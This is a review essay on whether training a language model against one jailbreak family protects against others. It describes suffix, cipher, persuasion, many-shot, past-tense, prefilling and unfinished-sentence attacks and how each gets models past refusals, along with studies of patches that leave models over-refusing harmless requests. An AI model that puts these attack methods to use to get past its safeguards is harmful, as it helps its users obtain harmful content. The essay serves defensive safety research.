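# Does training a language model against one kind of jailbreak protect it against others?

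## Attack families, patches and ways to measure whether a patch generalizes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to give harmful help it would refuse if asked directly. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT began spreading on social media when it was released in late 2022, and developers have trained their models against jailbreaks since. A patch trains the model, or retrains a filter, to stop a known attack. Patches often stop the attack they target, but it is less clear whether they also protect the model against attacks that were not in the training data. This matters because an attacker who finds one method blocked can try another.

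### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model is first pretrained to predict text in a very large collection of documents, after which it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Refusals come from later training. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with written refusals and trains the model until such refusals become likely, which is called refusal fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several of the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. In adversarial training, a program generates attacks against the model throughout training, and the model trains on those attacks.

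Developers cannot write down every way of phrasing a harmful request, so refusal training relies on generalization from a few examples of each harmful behaviour, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out. This generalization mostly works for plain requests, and jailbreaks are the cases where it fails.

### The attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that change the prompt in the same kind of way. The same change can be used in requests about different harmful topics, such as weapons or fraud. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts attacks by mechanism alone. Four families matter most for this question.

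Suffix attacks append a string, often meaningless to people, to a harmful request. An automated search finds the string by trying substitutions until the model is likely to start its answer by agreeing to the request.

In an encoding attack, the attacker writes the request in a cipher, a code or another unusual form, such as Morse code or Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits). The model decodes the request and answers it. These attacks are old but still in use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers of deployed systems, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers.

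Persuasion attacks give the model a social or emotional reason to comply, such as an appeal to authority or a story of urgent need. The request is written in fluent, ordinary language, so it lacks the odd-looking text of a suffix or cipher attack.

Many-shot attacks fill the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and put the real request at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern, and the effect grows roughly as a power law with the number of dialogues.

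Answer prefilling and multi-turn attacks also come up often. In prefilling, the attacker uses an interface that lets the caller write the first words of the model's reply, and supplies an agreeable opening for the model to continue. Multi-turn attacks approach the forbidden subject in small steps over a conversation. In Crescendo, a well-known example, a second language model steers the conversation.

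### Two causes of failure

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and later work still uses them to classify attacks. They tested 30 jailbreak methods, mainly on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, with 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing. Their measure was close to the now-standard attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

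Wei and colleagues call one cause of jailbreaks competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One of their attacks tells the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so instruction training favours obeying it, and a refusal would be an unlikely continuation after that phrase. When they replaced the agreeable phrase with a neutral greeting, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. The same explanation fits prefilling, where the attacker writes the opening of the answer directly.

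The other cause is mismatched generalization, which happens when safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. GPT-4 probably learned to read Base64 in pretraining, and its refusal examples probably contained none. Base64 requests succeeded 34% of the time. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo they succeeded 3% of the time, but safety training doesn't explain the lower rate, since the outcome was unclear in 91% of cases, mostly because the model could not understand the request. Maple and colleagues tested eight recent open models and found that encoding attacks produced unsafe answers less than 15% of the time, compared with 35.7% for role-play and templates. They warn that some of that difference may be because the models failed to decode the requests.

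The evidence for the two causes is indirect. Wei and colleagues could not inspect either company's training data, but they showed that attacks built on the two ideas worked, and that they worked much less well with the key element removed. The attack families do not divide neatly between the two causes. Encoding is a clear case of mismatched generalization and persuasion looks like competing objectives, but a suffix both pushes the model towards an agreeable opening and looks unlike anything in ordinary refusal data. The distinction still matters for patches because more examples can extend safety training to an uncovered form of request. Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives come from what the training optimizes and that more data will not remove them.

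### Three tests of a patch

Claims that a patch "generalizes" can refer to different experiments. The easiest test keeps the same attack but changes the harmful topic. A harder test uses an unseen variant, which is a new version of an attack whose family was in the training data. The hardest uses an unseen family, which has no examples in the training data.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran both of the easier tests. They took a few successful examples from each of six attack strategies, had a language model write many imitations, and used these to retrain a filter that screens prompts before they reach the chat model. The test requests did not overlap with the training requests. For the variants, they tested a filter trained on one classical cipher and numeric character codes against Morse code, and a filter trained on many-shot prompts against longer ones. With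 a single example of each strategy, the best method cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the known attacks and by 93.6% on the variants. Those are strong results, but all six strategies were in the training data, so the tests did not cover unseen families.

Even the easy test can give misleading results. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, describes a published set of suffix attacks whose prompts all make the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes. A detector could score well on this set just by recognizing that request, so the study introduces a replacement with 850 different requests.

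Testing a defence on unseen attack families requires leaving some families out of its training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) does this for a defence that rescales selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between positions in the text. The paper trains the defence separately on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and suffix attacks. The defence rejected an average of 96.4%, 98.3% and 97.2% of attacks, respectively, compared with 96.6% when trained on all three together. The average can be high even if the defence does badly on one family, so the figure for each family would also be useful.

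Whether an attack counts as a variant of one family or as a different family is partly a matter of judgement. For example, one variant Peng and colleagues used was a Crescendo conversation with the user's messages encoded in Base64 or a similar scheme, which makes it both a multi-turn attack and an encoding attack.

### Relative reduction

Attacks start from different success rates, which makes raw falls hard to compare. A relative reduction puts them on one scale:

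relative reduction = 1 − (success rate after the patch / success rate before the patch)

Here is an invented example. A developer trains a model against suffix attacks and then measures three families.

| Attack family | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix (in the training data) | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Encoding (unseen) | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| Persuasion (unseen) | 70% | 63% | 10% |

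The patch cut the success rate of persuasion attacks by seven percentage points and that of encoding attacks by five, which is a tenth of the original rate in each case. It cut the success rate of suffix attacks by nine tenths. A developer who reported only the first row would be accurate but would mislead readers about how well the patch generalizes.

The measure can be unreliable. With 100 test requests, chance alone could easily produce a fall from 50% to 45%. When an attack rarely worked to begin with, a single request can greatly change the result. For example, a fall from two successes to one is a 50% reduction.

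### Over-refusal

A model that refused every message would score 100% in all three rows. Maple and colleagues call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe." Any report of a patch therefore also needs the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests the model refuses. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives typical examples of such requests, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

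Patching a model against a jailbreak can make it refuse many more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion patched GPT-3.5 Turbo against one kind of rewording, using a training mix that was 30% refusals. The attack stopped working altogether, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound sensitive rose from 3% to 61%.

Testing a patched model only on ordinary harmless requests can miss overrefusal, because such requests seldom look like attacks. The model may answer them and still have learned to refuse anything in the attack's form. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play wrapping. A similar reaction to the jailbreak's form may explain why three of the eight models tested by Maple and colleagues gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. The models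 may instead have failed to understand the jailbreak, or the scoring may have been wrong. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but testing the models on harmless requests in the attack's form would help.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Human labelling is slow, so most studies use an automated judge to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. Early judges searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. Newer ones are classifiers built for the task, or language models following written instructions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of the newer judges on the same human-labelled answers. The two that agreed most closely with the human labels split the decision into parts, for instance by first checking whether the answer was a refusal and then how specific it was.

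An inaccurate scoring method can create a false difference between models. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first scored two generations of Meta's Llama models by phrase matching and got attack success rates of 16.8% and 40.8%. With a language-model judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. Part of the false gap arose because the phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so refusals typed with curly ones counted as successful attacks. The success rate also depends on how harmful an answer must be to count. Their second judge, which they had not yet validated against human labels, rated 62.3% of answers to encoding-type attacks as at least partly harmful but only 7.1% as clearly harmful.

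Language-model judges also disagree. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran three of them on 596 human-labelled answers and found that they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. A human audit for *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that 14% of the answers one judge had flagged on a small model were harmful, compared with 79% for a widely used classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges performed close to chance on 6,642 labelled answers. That result probably understates how well judges perform on a whole test set, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out most of the easy refusals.

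Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the damage. If a judge catches a share T of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of harmless ones, and the true success rate is a, the measured rate will on average be

T × a + F × (1 − a)

If a judge with T = 90% and F = 10% scores the invented example above, the success rate of the suffix attacks appears to fall from 58% to 14%. That is a reduction of 76%, while the true reduction is 92%. Constant error rates like these make a patch look weaker than it is. It is worse if the error rates change after the patch, which can happen because a patch can alter how the model writes. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

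A judge's published error rate may not apply to the benchmark it is used on. The judge in Maple and colleagues wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers in its calibration set, yet it flagged only 18.65% of all answers under attack in the benchmark. Its error rate on safe answers must have been lower in the benchmark, but how much lower is unknown.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ran from the lowest possible to the highest. Many studies count an attack as successful if any attempt works. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

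1 − (1 − p)^K

which climbs quickly. At p = 1%, 392 attempts, the number in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, give a 98% chance. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak at all, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a setting that makes its output very random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. For GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report 57% success with one reworded request and 88% with 20.

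How effective a patch appears depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose a hypothetical patch lowers the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 2% for every request. With one attempt, that is a relative reduction of 80%. With 50 attempts, the success rate falls from 99% to 64%, a relative reduction of only 36%. Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that works by mass resampling had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

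Comparisons between attack families need equal numbers of attempts, but often lack them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards against a genetic search, which tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and an attack run by a language model, which tried 24. A prompt that primes the model to refuse let through 75% of the genetic attacks and 7% of the language-model attacks. The unequal number of attempts could explain most of that gap. But a separate guard model let through only 3% of the genetic attacks and about 19% of the language-model attacks. Here the attack with fewer attempts succeeded more often, so the difference came from the attack family itself.

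### What the two hypotheses predict

On one view, refusal training gives a model a general disposition to recognize and refuse harmful requests, whatever their form. If so, a patch against one attack family would strengthen the recognition or the refusal, and attacks from unseen families should lose about as large a share of their success as attacks from the trained family. The model should still answer harmless requests written in the attack's form, and a combination of two patched attacks should fail.

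The rival view is that training produces a collection of specific patches, each covering prompts that resemble its examples. This predicts a pattern like the invented table, with a large reduction in one row and little in the others. It also predicts refusals of harmless requests that share the attack's form. Prompts that combine two attacks should often get through, since they may resemble the examples of neither. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes this last idea as a hypothesis.

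Role-play attacks never worked on Claude v1.3, but for each of the 32 requests at least one other attack did. This suggests a patch specific to role-play, but Wei and colleagues only inferred that the model had been trained against role-play attacks. They also had no earlier version to compare it with, so we can't calculate how much the training reduced any attack's success rate. The model also resisted several attacks that involved no role-play, including the agreeable-opening attack when used alone.

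The truth may lie between the two. Protection could spread among attacks that share a cause, so that training against persuasion helps with prefilling but does nothing for ciphers. It could also depend on how a model represents text internally. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training carries over from English to other languages but often fails when a request is put in the past tense, and they suggest that models represent different languages alike and different tenses differently. A patch could also have a large specific effect while slightly strengthening a general disposition, which would fit the 10% reductions in the invented table if they were real. Or generalization could depend more on the variety of attack families in the training data than on the amount of training on any one of them.

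## Refusal training on one kind of rewording or persuasion

Rewording and persuasion attacks use fluent sentences, often close to the ones a developer would write as refusal examples, so if refusals generalize to any attacks, they should generalize to these first. Attacks that use a suffix or a cipher look nothing like ordinary requests, so a model could easily fail to refuse them even after refusal training.

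### The past-tense attack

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a small change, turning each harmful request into a question about how people did the same thing in the past. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given a few examples, wrote 20 versions of each of 100 requests, which came from the public benchmark JailbreakBench and covered ten categories of harm. They counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the 20 versions drew a harmful answer, with GPT-4 as the main judge.

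The table gives the success rates under that judge. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
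| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Llama-3 8B did best, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion helped it with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) urging it to be safe, while the other models had their default ones. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. For GPT-4o, the past-tense rate was 88% when scored by GPT-4, 73% by a phrase-matching rule and 65% by Llama-3 70B. The past tense raised the success rate on every model under all three judges, though by only nine percentage points on Llama-3 8B under the strictest judge.

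The future-tense column is a control for the effect of rewording itself. Questions about the future worked less well than questions about the past on every model, and hardly worked at all on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so rewording alone doesn't explain the past tense's success. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the refusal examples may have contained more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat questions about history as more innocent. OpenAI's o1 models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, give some support to the second explanation. According to summaries of their reasoning, they often identified a past-tense request as potentially harmful but answered it because it was historical.

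The attack almost always worked on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. This may be because those requests contain telltale words that remain after the rewriting, which would mean the models' refusals depended partly on vocabulary.

Some of the successes were probably of little use to an attacker, because a model can fully answer a question about the past without giving usable instructions. Many of the o1 answers that the judges counted as harmful were general, such as advice on how to write a certain kind of article rather than the article itself. OpenAI's filters in front of the o1 models also blocked an average of 78% of direct requests and 27% of past-tense ones, so the o1 rates probably reflect the filters as well as the models' own refusals.

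The study also tested old suffixes that had been optimized for the same requests on Vicuna, an older open model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, these suffixes and the past-tense attack each succeeded 47% of the time, as judged by Llama-3 70B. On GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded 1% of the time and the past-tense attack 65%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that newer models can be patched against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. That is a reasonable reading, but OpenAI has not published what it trained GPT-4o on, and suffixes found on Vicuna may transfer less well to a newer model.

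The other side result concerns R2D2, an open model whose developers trained it against suffix attacks generated during training. It had the highest past-tense rate of the ten models, but it also complied with 23% of direct requests, far more than any other model. The high past-tense rate may therefore reflect weak refusals in general, rather than only a failure of the suffix training to protect against other kinds of attack. The study did not test the same model without the suffix training, so we can't calculate how much that training reduced the past-tense rate, if at all.

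### Patching the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. They paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests with a one-line refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. To stop the model from refusing everything, they mixed in ordinary conversations. Every run used the same 394 refusals and differed only in the number of conversations. The stated proportions imply about 19,300 conversations when refusals made up 2% of the training data, and about 900 when they made up 30%.

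| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success | Relative reduction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74% | – | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 68% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 97% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 61% |

The 2% in the fourth row is one success in 50 test requests, so the last three patches blocked the attack equally well. But the 5% mix caused about a third as much over-refusal as the 30% mix. The most diluted mix let through about a quarter of the attacks but added only three percentage points of over-refusal. Llama-3 8B had a similar attack success rate (27%) but refused 19% of the same harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off further.

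These results show that the gap came from missing examples, since a few hundred examples closed it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion classify it as what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalization. But they gave the patched models only the easiest test, which applied the same rewording to new requests. They already had future-tense versions of the requests, which would have made a good unseen variant, and old suffixes, which would have made an unseen family, but they don't report results on either for the patched models.

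The over-refusal figures have a similar gap. They come from 100 harmless requests that cover similar topics to the harmful ones but are not questions about the past, so they might not show whether a model had learned to refuse historical questions in general.

### Unfinished sentences

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, did test a patch on unseen variants, using a different kind of rewording. Their attack removes the question mark from a harmful request and adds the opening words of a reply, which the model tends to complete. They sort these openings into nine types by what each one introduces: a method, a numbered step, the first item in a sequence, an example, a tool, an outside source, an agreement, a hypothetical case or a correction.

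Averaged over the models, harmful answers rose from 26% for complete requests to 38% for incomplete ones. These rates count any answer the judge scored above zero for harm. With the threshold at the middle of the scale, the rates were 14% and 25%, and the gap disappeared only for the most extreme answers. The models often refused, but usually after finishing the sentence, when they had already given some of the harmful content. Openings that introduce a method or a numbered step worked best. Hypothetical and corrective openings worked less well than the complete request.

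The attack's success depends heavily on whether the prompt is inside a chat template, the set of markers that normally show a chat model where the user's message starts and ends. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, incomplete requests raised the success rate from 33% to 58% without the template, but only from 17% to 18% with it. On Qwen3-4B, they still raised it from 42% to 66% with the template. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the template out, so the weakness matters more there than in an ordinary chat service.

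For the patch, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 incomplete harmful prompts, each paired with an immediate refusal. Each prompt ended with a bare comma, words that introduce an example, or words that introduce a method. The harmful requests in these prompts came from a different dataset than the test requests, so the test requests were new to the model.

The patch worked well against the method opening, as the model complied less often and, when it refused, refused sooner. The patch made little difference against the example opening, even though that opening was in the training data. Among the types the model had not trained on, its resistance clearly improved only against the numbered step. Its resistance to the others changed little, and in several cases got worse.

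Kim and colleagues explain this by shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a surface cue that predicts the right answer in training. The phrase that introduces a method is distinctive, so the model can treat it as a warning sign. Commas and phrases that introduce examples are too common in harmless text to be useful as warnings. On this account, the model learned to recognize a phrase rather than the broader idea that a harmful request can be unfinished.

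This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. A more direct test would give the patched model harmless requests that end with the method phrase. If the phrase itself triggers the refusal, the model should refuse many of those too. The training data may also have encouraged the shortcut. Kim and colleagues describe only harmful prompts, and harmless ones with the same endings would have forced the model to base its refusals on the rest of the request.

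After training on incomplete prompts alone, the model improved more on complete harmful requests than on incomplete ones. The training seems to have strengthened refusal in general, rather than only against incomplete prompts, while unfinished sentences still made refusal harder. Kim and colleagues suggest that refusing abruptly conflicts with pretraining, which taught the model to continue a text coherently. If so, the attack exploits competing objectives, a problem that Wei and colleagues expected to persist even with more training data.

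The same patch harmed another model, Qwen3-4B, which tends to handle harmful requests by reinterpreting them in a safe way and seldom refuses outright. After it was trained on blunt refusals, its refusals came sooner, but it gave more harmful answers overall and its writing got worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the two styles. They had more success with an intervention that does not depend on the type of opening. They found neurons whose activity is associated with the end of a sentence. Doubling that activity brought more immediate refusals, but quadrupling it produced unrelated text.

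### Distance from the training examples

The numbered-step opening may have improved because, like the method opening, it presents the answer as a procedure. In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) measured resemblance directly and studied how the effect of a patch declines as resemblance falls. They fine-tuned three open models to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts, repeating each about 34 times, and tested them on 2,999 others. All the prompts came from WildJailbreak, a large public dataset that mixes many kinds of jailbreak.

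To measure distance, they ran each prompt through the model before the fine-tuning and condensed its internal activations into a list of numbers, v. The distance of a test prompt p is the distance to the closest training prompt q:

distance(p) = minimum over all q of ‖v(p) − v(q)‖

They rescaled this to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a curve to the refusal rates, which were based on ten answers per prompt. The curve is flat close to the training prompts, falls over a middle range and is flat again far away. The table gives the two flat levels and each model's average refusal rate before the patch.

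| Model | Before the patch (average) | After, near the training prompts | After, far from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 87% | 26% |

The patch was very effective on all three models for prompts close to the training prompts. On distant prompts, Llama and Qwen refused no more often than they had on average before the patch, but Mistral refused more than half, compared with about one in eight of all prompts before training. If Mistral's refusal rate on the distant prompts started at that average, the patch cut its compliance with them by about half and its compliance with the near ones by 95%, which would mean the patch had a substantial general effect as well as a strong local one.

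After the patch, refusal rates averaged 81% for Llama, 86% for Mistral and 74% for Qwen, much higher than the rates on distant prompts. This is largely because Wang and colleagues chose about 2,600 of the test prompts to lie close to the training prompts, to trace the curve in detail. Only 384 were a random sample. Judging by the averages alone, a reader would think the patch generalized widely, and a benchmark that happens to resemble a developer's training data would mislead in the same way.

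The size of the measured decline depends on the method used to condense the activations. Wang and colleagues tried several methods and displayed the one with the strongest result, so the figures in the table show the steepest decline. With another method, which uses only the activations at the last position in the prompt, Llama's refusal rate fell from 89% to 49% and Mistral's from 90% to 68%. With a third, the evidence for any decline on Mistral was weak. The direction of the change was still fairly consistent across methods.

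Over-refusal was low, with at most one refusal in 30 harmless prompts, though these were plain requests and not written like jailbreaks.

The study also doesn't separate distance from attack family. A distant prompt might use a new kind of jailbreak, or a familiar kind on a new topic. A second experiment in the paper gives some reason to think distance and attack family are related. Wang and colleagues applied 13 standard changes to prompts, such as paraphrasing them as a direct question or asking for the answer in a certain format. In all seven models, each change moved the prompts' activations in a similar way whatever the prompt was about. A single scaling and shift explained 81% to 90% of the variation. Each attack family might therefore have a typical distance from ordinary requests. But the table is based on a different summary of the activations, so the two results are hard to combine.

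Wang and colleagues also build a mathematical model of patching as a game. In each round a tester sends a jailbreak, and the developer trains on it and on variations of it. Training covers every prompt within a distance ε of an example, where ε is how far the patch generalizes. In the simplest version, prompts are points on a circle of length 1. The tester's prompts lie 1/p apart, and the developer can make variations by shifting a known prompt by multiples of 1/q. Whether the variations help depends on a critical value:

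ε* = gcd(p, q) / (p × q)

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor. With p = 5 and q = 3, the critical value is 1/15. A developer who has seen the prompt at 0 can shift it to 1/3, which is 1/15 away from the tester's prompt at 2/5. If the patch reaches further than that, it covers the prompt at 2/5 before the tester has sent it. If it doesn't, the variations don't help, and the developer has to learn all five prompts one at a time. Real prompts don't lie on a circle, so this is no evidence about language models, but it does show that when patches are local, a small difference in how far they reach can decide whether a developer blocks a prompt before an attacker uses it.

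### Removing the persuasion

If a model refuses harmful requests when they are plain but not when they are disguised, another option is to remove the disguise before the model answers. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tried this against persuasion attacks in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They fine-tuned a language model, using only persuasive prompts, to summarize each incoming prompt as its core question. The chat model then responded to the summary.

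They then tested the summarizer on other kinds of attack. They combined harmful requests with 77 hand-written jailbreak templates that set up imaginary scenarios, and sent them to Claude models. The summarizer stopped all 77. It also protected against variants from two automated tools, GPTFuzzer and Masterkey. These attacks are unseen families by the definition used here, so this test was more demanding than the one the past-tense patch faced.

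The summarizer probably succeeded because its job is easier than the chat model's. It only has to find the question, without recognizing an attack or judging whether a request is harmful. An imaginary scenario hides the question in much the same way as an emotional appeal does. By the same reasoning, the summarizer should also drop a meaningless suffix. The skill of summarizing generalized here, while the refusals came from the chat model's existing training on plain requests.

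How much protection the summarizer adds depends on how many of the templates would have worked without it. Claude v1.3, for example, already resisted role-play attacks without one. Summarizing also has a disadvantage for ordinary users, because reducing a long, careful prompt to a one-line question removes details.

### Training for the same answer

Consistency training tries to build the same ability into the chat model, by teaching it to give a disguised request the answer it would give to the plain one. Chua and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2024 to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The developer starts with a plain prompt and records the model's answer, y. The developer then adds a disguise to the prompt and trains the model to produce y anyway. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, a 2026 paper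 on a related method, gives the quantity that training minimizes as

loss = − Σ log P(y | x)

where the sum runs over the disguised prompts x, and P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the answer y to x. The loss is small when the model finds its own plain-prompt answer likely in spite of the disguise.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this method to jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They point out that developers don't have to write refusals by hand and can avoid training on outdated answers by generating fresh ones from each new model. They also tested a variant that matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts instead of its answers. They had expected the variant to do better, but matching answers protected more strongly against jailbreaks. Matching activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused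 harmless requests.

Another comparison, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), found a larger difference between the two methods on prefilling attacks. Averaged over two models, matching answers cut the attack rate from 0.44 to zero, while matching activations raised it to 0.65. These figures measure each method against the kind of attack it was trained on, so they don't show whether protection spreads to other kinds.

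Consistency training is limited by the model's answers to the plain prompts. If a model already complies with a plain harmful request, the training teaches it to comply with the disguised version too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines the broader concern that the method can reinforce bad behaviour a model already has.

The most detailed jailbreak results come from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. They suspected that training on recorded answers leads a model to memorize the wording of its examples. In their version, the model writes its own answer to the disguised prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores that answer word by word (strictly, token by token). For the token y at position t, the score is

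δ(t) = log P_model(y(t) | disguised prompt) − log P_copy(y(t) | plain prompt)

with both probabilities also depending on the answer so far. A large positive score means that the model is writing something the copy would be unlikely to write in reply to the plain request, and training pushes such scores down. Suppose the model starts to play along with a harmful story. The copy, which has seen only the bare request and would refuse it, gives those words a low probability, so the model learns to avoid them.

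Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests disguised as role-play and tested them on 100 others. Before training, the disguises succeeded on 32% to 38% of the test requests. After training, they succeeded on at most about 4% with recorded answers and 1% with the new method. That difference is too small to show which method works better.

They then built a stronger attacker for each trained model by using reinforcement learning to reward a small language model for jailbreaks that worked on that particular target. Each attacker could make up to 40 attempts per request. The table gives the attackers' success rates on 83 requests not used in their training, and the targets' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

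| Model | Consistency training | Attack success | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 40.9% |
| | Recorded answers | 16.9% | 39.4% |
| | Model's own answers | 0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57.1% |
| | Recorded answers | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| | Model's own answers | 1.2% | 37.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 62.6% |
| | Recorded answers | 0% | 3.5% |
| | Model's own answers | 0% | 57.6% |

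Training on the model's own answers held up very well, even against an attacker with 40 attempts. Training gpt-oss-20b on recorded answers gave a perfect defence, but a much less useful one, because the model then scored only 3.5% on GPQA. That is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. The new method also did damage, despite the paper's title. Qwen3-8B lost 19 percentage points on GPQA and 22 on a mathematics test, and Qwen3-4B lost 16 on a test of following instructions.

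None of these tests used a family of attacks unseen in training. Han and colleagues state that all their prepared attacks were role-play or imaginary scenarios, with no suffixes or ciphers. The trained attacker could invent its own prompts, but it worked from examples of the same kind and was instructed to look for creative framings and scenarios. The experiment therefore shows strong protection against unseen variants of the same family, including variants aimed at the particular model.

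It is also unclear whether the models learned to ignore the role-play and respond to the request underneath, as consistency training should in principle teach, or to refuse anything resembling these role-plays. A model that learned the former would still help with a harmless request presented as role-play. But every request in this jailbreak training was harmful, so either behavior would have satisfied the training equally well. Adding harmless requests in the same role-plays would rule out blanket refusal, because the copy would answer the plain versions and the model would have to answer the disguised ones.

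## Training against many-shot attacks

Adding more dialogues to any many-shot prompt creates a variant that wasn't seen in training. Peng and colleagues tested their retrained filter on longer prompts, and a model trained to resist many-shot attacks can be tested the same way. Two groups have trained such models, but they disagree about whether the training removes the effect of adding dialogues or only delays it.

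### Learning from the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For instance, after several English words with French translations, the model will translate the next word. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues argue that many-shot attacks exploit the same ability. The invented dialogues serve as examples of the task of answering harmful requests.

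The table shows how often the attack worked on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, for four kinds of harmful request. A prompted language model judged the responses and matched human labels about 98% of the time.

| Dialogues | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
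| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Two results support the in-context learning account. Models improved along the same kind of curve on six harmless tasks, including trivia and commonsense questions. Larger models, which tend to learn faster from examples, also gave harmful answers after fewer dialogues. If the attack relies on the same mechanism as ordinary learning from examples, it may be hard to remove the weakness without damaging that useful ability.

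Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, model the process as a reasoner updating its beliefs. Suppose the model is weighing whether the text shows an assistant that complies with harmful requests or one that refuses them. Each dialogue in which the assistant complies shifts the odds by some factor r:

odds after n dialogues = starting odds × r^n

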